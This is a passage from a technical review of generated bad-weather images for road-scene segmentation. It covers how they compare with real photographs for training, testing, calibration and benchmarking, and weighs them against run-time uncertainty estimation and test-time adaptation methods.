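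Few studies have examined in detail how many synthetic bad-weather images a network needs, a question that *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) calls underexplored. Kim and colleagues did so by combining 6,000 game frames with different numbers of generated images and training DAFormer with FLEX-Seg. The table gives the average mIoU on real photographs.

| Generated images | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
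|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and Dark Zurich | 35.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| All five test sets | 46.0 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 48.7 |

Plain DAFormer, trained without generated images, scored 27.9 in adverse conditions (ACDC and Dark Zurich). The first 2,000 generated images and FLEX-Seg's training changes together added about 8 points. Each additional 2,000 images added about half a point until the gains stopped at 10,000 images, for a further 2 points in total. A small team may therefore get most of the benefit from a few thousand varied images.

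In the Bosch study, real photographs improved results much more per image than generated ones. Adding ACDC's real bad-weather training photographs raised the average bad-weather score by 3.9 points, four times the gain from a generated set about five times as large. This may be partly because GAN conversions and filters reuse the layouts of existing clear-weather photographs, while real bad-weather photographs also add new streets and objects.

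The best mixture of original and generated images depends on how much of the original the generator preserves. Adding the unedited photographs to Suryanto and colleagues' edited ones made almost no difference. In bad weather, the three convolutional networks averaged 49.7 without the unedited photographs and 49.8 with them, while the three transformers averaged 56.9 without them and 56.3 with them. With the ControlNet images, which keep only the label map, adding the original photographs recovered about half of the loss. Hariat and colleagues' networks depended even more on real photographs, since training on Robusta's images alone gave barely half the usual score.

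The mix of simulated and real clear images used to train the generator matters less. When Shapiro and colleagues replaced 10 percent of DAUNIT's simulated clear images with real ones, the resulting detector's average precision rose from 32.7 to 33.0. When they replaced 30 percent, it fell to 32.3.

Variety probably matters more than any of these proportions. Taori and colleagues trained classifiers on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both standard and shifted test images, but they didn't change effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what standard accuracy predicts. If the same holds for road scenes, generating a street the network has never seen will help it more than generating a tenth version of a familiar German street.

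## Using generated images to predict and calibrate real performance

Developers who need to choose a network for night driving but have no labelled night photographs usually compare the candidates' clear-weather scores. They can instead generate night scenes from existing label maps, run every candidate network on them and check the outputs against the maps. The same images can also help correct a network's confidence for a condition missing from its training data. Images too flawed for training may still be good enough for both uses, because the test only has to rank the networks correctly, and correcting the confidence can mean fitting a single number.

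### Forty networks in generated and real weather

Loiseau and colleagues tested whether networks' performance on generated images predicts their performance on real ones. They collected 40 public networks from 15 families, from the small MobileNetV3 to large transformers such as SegFormer and SETR, all trained only on Cityscapes. They generated images with a ControlNet, using label maps from the Cityscapes validation set and prompts for India, fog, rain, snow and night. They measured each network's mIoU on clear Cityscapes photographs, on the generated images, and on real photographs from ACDC or the Indian Driving Dataset.

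The table shows how well scores on each kind of test image predicted scores on real photographs. The values are Pearson correlations, which are 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relation.

| Real condition | Clear photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL (larger version) | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 | – |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (physics-based fog) |
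| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (GAN) |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (GAN) |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (GAN) |

Clear-weather scores predict performance reasonably well in fog and on Indian streets but poorly in snow and at night, where scores on generated images predicted it far better. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 63 percent of randomly chosen pairs of networks were ranked in the right order, and a correlation of 0.85 would mean that about 82 percent were.

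For India and fog, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted real performance no better than clear photographs did. They did slightly worse for India, but the difference means little because, with 40 networks, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.84. SDXL did much better in both conditions. The physics-based simulator, which adds fog according to depth, came between the two diffusion models, but it works only for fog and writing it required knowledge of the optics. A cruder hand-written fog overlay reached a correlation of 0.70, so the clear photographs would have been a better test. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between overlaid and real fog with a different set of networks, so the correlation evidently depends on the networks as well as the images.

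The GAN nearly matched the diffusion models, although it had the advantage of training on real bad-weather photographs. By FID, its night images were further from real night photographs than unaltered daylight images were, yet the correlation between scores on its images and scores on real night photographs was more than twice as high. FID is therefore a poor way to choose a generator for testing. Test images may only need to be dark in roughly the right way, but Loiseau and colleagues did not test this with photographs darkened by a simple filter.

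Some of the high correlation at night probably comes from a large gap between convolutional networks and transformers. In Loiseau and colleagues' results on real night images, four convolutional networks scored between 11.8 and 16.6, and three transformers between 30.6 and 40.2. Any test that separates the two groups will correlate well with these scores, even if it cannot distinguish between transformers. The seven networks' scores on generated images mostly rose with their real scores, but there is no correlation for transformers alone, and a developer today would probably be choosing between transformers.

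The correlations stabilized at about 500 generated images. At four seconds per image, generating a test set of that size for a new condition takes a little over half an hour.

### Why a correct ranking does not give a failure rate

Adding a constant to all the real scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change their correlation with the generated scores. Suppose three networks score 40, 45 and 50 on generated snow. The correlation is exactly 1 whether they score 20, 30 and 40 on real snow or 60, 65 and 70. The generated images rank the networks perfectly in both cases, but the middle network's 45 corresponds to a real score of 30 in the first case and 65 in the second. Only labelled photographs of real snow, which the developer does not have, could show which is right.

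The same problem appears in four of the networks that Loiseau and colleagues tested in snow:

| Network | Clear photographs | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

Scores on the generated images rank all four models in the same order as their real scores. They also separate DeepLab from SegFormer, which score the same in clear weather but 12 points apart in real snow. However, the generated scores are too low by 2 points for MobileNet and by 15 for SETR, so no fixed correction would turn them into real scores.

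In snow, the networks score lower on generated images than on real ones, so the error is at least cautious. At night the generated scores are too high, with plotted values roughly between 20 and 50, compared with 0 to 40 on real images. A developer who took the generated scores literally would think the networks safer at night than they are.

The average over classes also hides large differences in how well the test works. These are the correlations for single classes, using Stable Diffusion 1.5:

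| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.16 |
| Rider | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Pole | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Results for cars transfer fairly well in every condition, but results for riders hardly transfer in fog, snow or India. Loiseau and colleagues link some of the lowest values, such as the one for bicycles in India, to classes that are rare in that condition. Diffusion models also draw bicycles badly, as FrozenDrive's results showed, so a network's score on generated bicycles may depend mostly on how it reacts to the generator's mistakes. A developer who picked the network with the best mIoU on generated fog could easily end up with one that is worse at finding cyclists.

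### Temperature scaling

A network that is 95 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time can be made more honest without any retraining. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of class $i$. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.87 at $T = 1$ and 0.67 at $T = 2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label map and the mIoU do not change. Engineers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average $-\log p$ for the correct class on a set of labelled images. If those images show clear weather, where the network is mostly right, $T$ comes out too low for fog.

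Loiseau and colleagues fitted the temperatures on generated images of each condition, then measured the calibration error on real photographs. The error fell for all 40 networks in rain, 38 in snow, 37 in fog and 36 at night. They report this as more than 90 percent of networks on the four ACDC conditions, though the night figure is exactly 90. On Indian streets, the error fell for 29 of the 40 networks (72.5 percent).

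Counting the networks that improved is a lenient measure because networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. When they are, any modest rise in the temperature $T$ reduces the error, even if the best value is much higher. Temperatures fitted on real photographs of the condition reduced the error more.

However, the comparison with real photographs is imperfect because the calibration methods differed. With generated images, Loiseau and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each class and applied the one for the predicted class, but with real photographs they fitted one temperature for the whole network. In a separate test on generated images, class-by-class temperatures worked better than a single one for the more robust networks and worse for the weaker ones. This could partly explain their finding that robust networks gained most from calibration on generated weather.

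A fairer comparison fitted one temperature per network, using either generated images or clear Cityscapes photographs. The generated images gave clearly better calibration in the shifted conditions. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who has no real data from the new condition.

Separate calibration temperatures for fog and night are useful only if the car knows which condition it is in, so Loiseau and colleagues also tried a single mixed set. They asked ChatGPT for cities and weather that would represent the whole world, and generated 64 images for each of its 28 answers, which included Cairo, sandstorms and autumn. Calibrating on this set improved every network they tested in fog, rain, snow and at night, and 78.6 percent of them in India. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of networks out of 40, so they probably tested fewer here, such as 14 or 28.

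Leaving out the prompt for rain did not change the result in real rain. Loiseau and colleagues take this as a hint that the method generalises to unforeseen conditions. But the remaining prompts included "hurricane" and "lightning", so some images may well have shown rain anyway.

### Inpainted objects as a test

Loiseau and colleagues also tested the 40 networks on images with inpainted armchairs, zebras and other unknown objects. None of the networks was built to detect such objects, so the researchers computed an anomaly score from either the entropy of the class probabilities or the highest class score before the softmax. For the comparison with real images, they used the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

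Selecting images by hand had little effect when they were used for training, but it mattered for testing. With entropy as the anomaly score, AUROC on the 656 hand-selected images had a correlation of 0.84 with AUROC on real photographs, compared with 0.63 for all 23,040 images. The gap was smaller with the highest class score (0.81 versus 0.76). A detector can still learn something from a crude object in a training image, but in a test the object may be too easy or too hard to detect for reasons unrelated to real hazards.

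These correlations do not make the absolute figures reliable either. False-positive rates at 95 percent recall ranged from roughly 20 to 45 percent on the inpainted images and from roughly 20 to 90 percent on the real ones. The inpainted images keep their familiar Cityscapes backgrounds, while the real photographs also show unfamiliar places. Loiseau and colleagues observe that these unfamiliar backgrounds alone cause the weaker networks to raise false alarms on ordinary pixels.

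### The BRAVO benchmark

The 656 selected images became part of BRAVO, a public benchmark for the reliability of road segmentation. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six sets of test images. Two sets, ACDC and SegmentMeIfYouCan, contain real images. The other four contain Cityscapes validation images altered with inpainted objects, raindrops on the lens, light flares, or random textures in place of the road and sidewalk.

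The benchmark gives one score for accuracy and calibration combined and another for detecting unknown objects. The final index is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either is low. One entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 got an index of 33.6, below the plain average of 44.4.

The 2024 challenge drew nearly 100 submissions. A team from Eindhoven won with an index of 77.9. The next team that trained only on Cityscapes, as Eindhoven did, scored almost 17 points lower. The Eindhoven team attached a single linear layer to DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on a large collection of web images, and fine-tuned the whole network. The best index among entrants who could train on several driving datasets was 62.6. When the Eindhoven team replaced its smallest DINOv2 backbone with one pretrained on ImageNet, the index fell from 69.9 to 54.1.

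The winning network had a calibration error of 2.0 percent without temperature scaling, compared with 30.7 percent for the organisers' SegFormer baseline. Pretraining does not explain this result, because the network pretrained on ImageNet, with the same kind of linear layer, had an error of 1.7 percent. When the team used a Mask2Former decoder on its largest backbone instead, mIoU rose slightly, to 78.2, and the calibration error rose to 5.0 percent. The team could not explain why its calibration errors were so low.

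*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* later confirmed the advantage of DINOv2. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) introduced EoMT, a simplified transformer, which scored 84.2 mIoU on Cityscapes and 77.2 on BRAVO. Networks built on DINOv2 beat one built on the Swin backbone by more than 7.8 points on BRAVO, although they were about equal on Cityscapes. (The 77.2 is an mIoU and cannot be compared with the winner's index of 77.9.)

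BRAVO also shows how submissions' results on altered images correlate with their results on real ones. Results on the inpainted objects had a correlation of 0.69 with those on SegmentMeIfYouCan, lower than the roughly 0.8 that Loiseau and colleagues found, and 0.74 with those on ACDC's night photographs. The score for the inpainted set also includes ordinary segmentation accuracy, which helps explain the higher correlation with the night photographs. The raindrop images predicted results in real fog (0.88) better than in real rain (0.80), and the light-flare images predicted results in real rain (0.94) better than the raindrop images did. These sets seem to measure general robustness to disturbed images more than the ability to cope with the disturbance they depict.

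UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) adds a track for networks trained only on synthetic datasets, but it still bars entrants from using generative models to augment their training data. This rule stops networks from gaining an advantage on the inpainted test set by learning patterns typical of a generator. It also means that BRAVO's rankings cannot show whether generated training images make networks more reliable.

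### When training and test images come from the same generator

Suppose Stable Diffusion always draws pedestrians at night with a faint bright outline. A network trained on its images could learn to look for the outline, and would then do well on a test made with Stable Diffusion but badly on a dark road. The 40 networks that Loiseau and colleagues tested were trained only on real photographs, so they could not have learned this shortcut. The correlations they found are therefore not evidence about networks trained on generated images.

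Results from detectors of unknown objects suggest that the danger is real. On the inpainted test set of de Jorge and colleagues, the RPL detector trained on inpainted objects did better than the one trained on pasted objects, but the order was reversed on the real photographs of the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track. Although the inpainted results agreed with those on Lost & Found, a developer who relied on the inpainted test would have chosen the worse detector for scenes unlike Cityscapes.

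Loiseau and colleagues' ControlNet ranks networks well, but Suryanto and colleagues found that it makes poor training data. A network trained on its images might still score well on other images from the same ControlNet, even if it performs poorly on real ones, although nobody appears to have tested this. Temperature scaling has the same weakness. If a network performs better on the generated images than on real ones, its temperature will be set too low and it will remain overconfident on the road.

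Using a different generator for the test reduces the problem but does not remove it, because most of these generators were trained on similar collections of web pictures. This training data also limits how far the correlations can be extended. Loiseau and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it uses no images from ACDC or the Indian Driving Dataset, but Stable Diffusion's training data included many pictures of night and snow. Researchers can check a generated test only in conditions for which real labelled photographs exist, and people often photograph those conditions. For floods and burning buildings, Loiseau and colleagues show examples in which stronger networks produce visibly better label maps, but they do not report a correlation. A generator trained on few images of flooded motorways may draw them unconvincingly, and a backbone pretrained on web images may be weak on the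 same scenes.

### What such evidence can support in a safety argument

Loiseau and colleagues propose using generated tests as a first validation step, to discard weak prototypes before expensive trials on real roads. This is sensible because wrongly rejecting a good network only loses the developer a candidate, and a bad network that wrongly passes must still go through the real trials. They also imagine generated tests eventually replacing real ones entirely, but the evidence so far does not come close to supporting that.

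Failures on generated images are more informative than successes. If a network labels a generated pedestrian in fog as road, an engineer can look at the image, decide whether the pedestrian is well drawn and stage a similar scene on a test track. But if a network makes no serious error on 500 independent images, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a fleet that met the situation 500 times a week would make about three serious errors a week. This limit applies only to scenes like those the generator draws, and it does not depend on how many images are needed for a stable ranking.

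The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no part of the vehicle has broken, such as when the perception module misreads a scene. It requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Generated images fit most naturally into the work on known scenarios, because someone has to think of a scenario to write a prompt for it. An engineer can generate a thousand images of a flooded road, but a scenario that nobody has thought of will seldom appear in the test set.

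The EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. These requirements do not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

Industry has meanwhile moved from generating single images to generating whole drives. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and the scene responds to what the simulated car does. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text prompt, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive along a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street.

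The announcement contains no benchmark results, so it doesn't show how well behaviour in these scenes predicts behaviour on the road. Waymo presents the scenes as a more rigorous safety benchmark, while Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes them as worlds for the driving system to train on. If Waymo does both, it will need a way to keep training and testing separate.

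Waymo's vehicles have since had trouble on real flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The federal recall report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), says the software may let a vehicle "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November, it recalled all 4,488 vehicles after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls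 On The Same Day*.

None of these reports attributes the failures to generated data or to a lack of it. In the flooding case, Fox Business describes vehicles that slowed after detecting the water but did not stop. This illustrates a limit of segmentation tests on both real and generated images, because a network can label every pixel of a flooded road correctly and the car can still drive into the water if the planning software makes the wrong decision.

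## Computation before deployment against computation at run time

A developer who trains on generated images does the extra computation once, before the vehicle leaves the factory. A run-time method, which improves or checks the network's output on the road, adds computation to every frame in every vehicle. Loiseau and colleagues needed four seconds to generate each image on an RTX 2080, an older consumer graphics card. At that rate, generating one image for each of the 2,975 Cityscapes training layouts takes about 3.3 hours. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in four seconds, so generating even one such image during driving would take too long.

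Newer graphics cards and generators that need fewer denoising steps reduce this figure. If a generator needed four steps instead of 25, and each step took as long as before, an image would take about 0.64 seconds, in which time the car would travel about nine metres. That is still too slow for a camera that records ten frames a second, which allows only 0.1 seconds per image.

The 3.3 hours are only part of the up-front work. Loiseau and colleagues first had to train their ControlNet, and Hariat and colleagues trained Robusta's coarse generator for 200 passes through the data and its fine generator for another 100. The developer then has to retrain the segmentation network, test it again and send it to the fleet. The developer must repeat part of this work for each new hazard.

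### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, each trained from different random starting weights. If four networks put the probability that a pixel is road at 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25, the average is 0.60, whereas the first network alone would have given 0.95. The disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since the networks were all trained on the same images.

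Monte Carlo dropout measures disagreement between several passes through a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and here it stays on in the vehicle, so each pass over the same frame gives a slightly different result. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on embedded platforms, describes the method as easy to add to a trained network but coarse in its estimates, which are often too low for epistemic uncertainty. The network also needs dropout layers, which most leading segmentation networks lacked in 2019, according to *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* by Lis, Nakka and colleagues from that year. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports little gain beyond 20 to 30 passes in experiments on medical images, where dropout tended to mark large regions as slightly uncertain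 instead of locating the errors.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) reports timings for several methods on one network, which combines the small version of SAM2, a large pretrained encoder, with a light decoder. The dropout version makes ten passes. To save computation, the sub-ensemble runs the encoder once and attaches ten decoders to it. Test-time augmentation averages the predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the frame. The evidential network, explained below, needs only one pass. The rain and fog are overlays at their strongest settings, and the distance is how far a car travels at 50 km/h before the result is ready.

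| Method | Time (ms) | Distance (m) | mIoU, clear | mIoU, rain | mIoU, fog | Calibration error, rain (%) | Calibration error, fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 | 0.8 | 76.6 | 46.7 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Evidential network | 73 | 1.0 | 70.8 | 40.9 | 51.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 | 2.8 | 76.8 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Sub-ensemble | 315 | 4.4 | 74.4 | 45.7 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
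| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

These times come from an A100, a data-centre card, and a vehicle's computer would probably be slower. The sub-ensemble adds 257 milliseconds to each frame. For one vehicle recording ten frames a second, 77 minutes of video (about 46,000 frames) would take as much extra computing time as Loiseau and colleagues' generator needs for its 2,975 images, even though the sub-ensemble was timed on a much faster card.

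The extra computation time did not reliably improve the confidence estimates. In fog, all four methods had a higher calibration error than the plain network. The sub-ensemble was better at ranking pixels by risk, and 89 percent of the wrongly labelled pixels in fog exceeded its uncertainty threshold, compared with 80 percent for the plain network. But Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so half of all pixels exceed it by definition, which is too many for the warning to be of much use to planning software.

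Some of these drawbacks look avoidable. The decoder has a dropout layer just before its last step. If no other dropout was active, everything before that layer gives the same result on each pass, so it needs computing only once, yet the reported time is eleven times that of a single pass. The sub-ensemble's lower accuracy may also come from its training, in which each batch of images updated only one of the ten decoders. *U-SEG* (2026), a large comparison across datasets and networks, similarly finds that sampling methods give useful uncertainty estimates under many conditions, but that engineers have to make sure those conditions hold.

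On Cityscapes-C, a network trained with Robusta's generated images matched the mIoU of Deep Ensembles with one pass instead of four. However, its calibration error was almost six points higher, and better confidence estimates are a large part of the reason for running an ensemble. With added rain, Robusta's network led the ensemble by 2.8 points of mIoU, but its calibration error was 1.8 points higher. Temperature scaling might reduce this gap without further passes, but Hariat and colleagues did not try it. They also did not test an ensemble of networks trained on Robusta's images, although a developer could combine the two methods.

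Four passes per frame can be fast enough for driving. Leta and colleagues timed DDRNet at 350 frames a second, so four copies run one after another would still process about 87, more than most driving cameras record. The main alternative to such an ensemble is one larger network that uses the same computing time, and nobody seems to have compared the two in fog.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

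If a single pass could give a good uncertainty estimate, the objection that run-time methods need too much computation would mostly disappear. The simplest estimates, such as the entropy of the class probabilities, need almost no computation beyond the normal pass.

An evidential network replaces the softmax with a count of evidence. It outputs a non-negative amount $e_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and its uncertainty is

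$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_c (e_c + 1)}.$$

With 19 classes and no evidence, $u$ is 1. With a total evidence of 171, it is 19/(19 + 171) = 0.1. This idea is attractive because two pixels with the same most likely class can have very different amounts of evidence. In tests by Landgraf and colleagues, the method added only 15 milliseconds, but it was the least accurate and worst calibrated method in all three street settings.

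Other methods compress the ensemble. MIMO trains one network to make several predictions in a single pass. Packed ensembles divide a network into narrow subnetworks that run side by side. Distillation trains one network to reproduce both the average and the spread of an ensemble's predictions, which moves the ensemble's computation from run time back into training.

In the tests by Hariat and colleagues, MIMO did no better than an ordinary network on Cityscapes-C. It scored 40.7 mIoU compared with 40.9, and its calibration error was slightly higher, at 23.5 percent compared with 22.4. This is weak evidence against packed or distilled ensembles, which work differently and might do better. A fair test would be to train a packed or distilled ensemble on generated images and compare it with a full ensemble on real fog and night photographs.

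### Regenerating the scene to find unknown objects

Lis and colleagues put a conditional GAN to work inside the vehicle. Their detector handles each frame in three steps:

1. A segmentation network produces a label map. An unknown object, such as a crate on the road, gets some wrong label.
2. The generator pix2pixHD draws a new street scene from that label map. If the crate's label is "road", the new image shows asphalt there.
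3. A discrepancy network compares the two images and marks the regions that differ in content.

Subtracting one image from the other would fail in the third step, because the generator has no information about the colour of the cars or the direction of the light. The discrepancy network therefore compares features from a pretrained classifier and also receives the predicted labels. To train it, Lis and colleagues gave random objects in ordinary scenes a wrong label, such as labelling a car as a building, then generated an image from the altered map. The network learned to find the mislabelled objects, so its training required no examples of unknown objects.

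Lis and colleagues tested the detector on Lost & Found and on 60 photographs of road hazards that they collected from the web. On both, it had a higher AUROC than dropout sampling and an ensemble of four networks. These two uncertainty methods raised many false alarms in irrelevant parts of the scene.

Regenerating the image takes a lot of computation. Hariat and colleagues count 161 billion multiply-add operations for one pass of pix2pixHD and its discriminators. A detector would not need the discriminators, but it would have to run the discrepancy network. Lis and colleagues also tested a version that compares the photograph with the predicted labels, without regenerating the image. It was less accurate than the full detector but competitive. A developer short of computing time could use that version and leave the generator out of the car.

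Later detectors refined the comparison. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, used it to find ordinary segmentation errors as well as unknown objects. They report a 20 percent gain in AUPR on StreetHazards. This must be a relative gain, because the best detector that Hariat and colleagues tested there three years later reached only 15.6. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) adds the segmentation network's uncertainty maps to the comparison. On the Fishyscapes benchmark, this combination outperformed either uncertainty or regeneration alone. It also works with lighter networks, and the paper calls it ready for deployment on that basis, but even a light version has to generate an image for every frame.

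### Restoring the image before segmentation

Restoration removes fog, rain or noise from the frame before an unchanged segmentation network processes it. This is convenient for a developer who cannot retrain the network. Shapiro and colleagues say that restoration adds latency and often fails when several kinds of weather occur together, but they are summarizing the field and did not measure this themselves.

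The added run time depends heavily on the model that restores the images. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) found that an image classifier took 810 times as long with a diffusion model that turns damaged images back into clean-looking ones. At that ratio, a network that normally needs 10 milliseconds per frame would need about eight seconds.

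A restorer also cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. It can only fill the gap with something plausible, which for a foggy lane is an empty road. The segmentation network would then label that road with high confidence.

Leta and colleagues pretrain an encoder to remove weather effects and use its features to guide the segmentation network. They discard the decoder when they fine-tune on real bad-weather photographs, so the vehicle doesn't generate a restored image. It still runs the guidance encoder, but most of what the system learns from restoration is stored in the weights before deployment.

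### Adapting the network on the road

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself, using the unlabelled images that arrive during driving. The lightest version, AdaBN, replaces the averages and spreads stored in the normalisation layers with values from the current images. Tent goes further and adjusts the learned scale and shift in those layers to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

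If the network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.6 for road and 0.4 for sidewalk, the entropy is 0.67. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces it to 0.33, whether or not the pixel is road. Tent therefore relies on the network being right more often than wrong when adaptation starts. CoTTA uses a more cautious method, which averages predictions over altered copies of the image to get pseudo-labels and adjusts the weights slowly towards them.

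Researchers usually evaluate these methods as though incoming data paused during each update. Alfarra and colleagues instead sent images at a constant speed. If a method is three times slower than the stream, it can adapt only to every third batch, and the latest version of the network labels the others. This assumes that a second copy of the network can run while the first one adapts. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) removes this assumption, so batches that arrive while the network is busy are lost. Both teams used the same architecture to classify heavily corrupted ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first two columns from Alfarra and colleagues and the last from Sreeram and colleagues.

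| Method | Stream waits | Constant stream, second copy available | Constant stream, late batches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| AdaBN | 31.5 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 42.7 | 38.4 | 16.6 |
| CoTTA | 38.5 | 32.0 | – |
| SAR, a refinement of Tent | 43.8 | 36.6 | 7.8 |

With a second copy of the model, Tent keeps most of its advantage. Without one, it does worse than no adaptation, because it handles only 41.2 percent of the batches and gets 40.3 percent of those right, for an overall accuracy of 16.6 percent. Its predictions arrive barely a millisecond late. Nearly all of the delay comes after the prediction, when the next batch has to wait for Tent to update the weights.

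This is the harshest setting, in which images arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them. When Sreeram and colleagues slowed the stream to a quarter of that speed, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without a time limit. An engineer therefore needs to know how much spare computing capacity the vehicle has before choosing a method.

Stopping run-time adaptation partway can be worse than letting it finish late. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second of extra computation and then froze the network. Five of the six methods that update weights by gradient descent, including Tent, fell to an accuracy of 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among a thousand classes. Their normalisation statistics had not settled when the updates stopped. A network that adapts on the road can fail in this way, and it is also no longer the network that the developer tested.

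The methods perform differently on road segmentation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists mIoU scores for a SegFormer trained on Cityscapes and adapted to ACDC's real photographs. The network scored 56.7 without adaptation, 54.2 with Tent, 59.3 with CoTTA and 62.2 with the newer Hybrid-TTA, which runs about 20 times as fast as comparable methods. The survey attributes Tent's lower score to SegFormer's use of mostly a different kind of normalisation from the one Tent adjusts. At night, CoTTA raised the score only from 40.3 to 42.8.

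Adaptation's gains of 2.6 to 5.5 points are at least as large as those from generated weather on comparable networks. DGInStyle's images, for example, added 2.5 points on ACDC for a DAFormer trained on Cityscapes. The test set-ups differ, however, and adaptation has the advantage of using images of the actual weather. The gains from the two methods could also add up, because a network trained on generated night scenes would make fewer errors for the adaptation to reinforce.

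### Measurements on embedded computers

Few of these methods have timings from the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. *When to Adapt* (2026) times a segmentation system on a walking robot with a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer that many driving researchers also use. The system adapts by loading and merging small sets of weights that suit the surroundings. The camera records ten frames a second, but the system processes only 4.2, so it skips every other frame.

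Adapting on each of the 2,735 frames would have added 25 minutes to a recording of about nine minutes. The robot adapts only when several signals all indicate that the scene has changed. It made 12 such updates, which added seven seconds in total, or about 0.6 seconds each. A car at 50 km/h would travel eight metres during each update, which is tolerable if the old weights keep working in the meantime.

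Memory can rule out a method before speed does. *EmbodiTTA* (2025) uses a Jetson Orin Nano with eight gigabytes of memory, and in its classification tests some competing methods needed more than that and had to run on a server. Updating the weights by gradient descent takes more memory than updating only the normalisation statistics, because the computer must store intermediate results from the whole network.

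*AdaptAV* (2026) moves model adaptation from the vehicle to the cloud. A small test vehicle uploads video, and a larger cloud model labels it and retrains the vehicle's own model. This suits gradual changes, such as a new season or city, but it needs a good connection and cannot help with an obstacle that has just appeared.

### Hazards that nobody generated

Advocates of run-time methods have a strong reply to the argument about computation, because generated data cover only the conditions that someone thought of. Sreeram and colleagues argue that augmentation during training cannot cover every combination of real-world changes, and that adaptation is meant to handle the combinations left after a developer has trained on the foreseeable ones. If wildfire ash turns the sky orange, an adaptive network can begin adjusting within seconds, while a fleet that depends on generated data has to wait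 for its next update.

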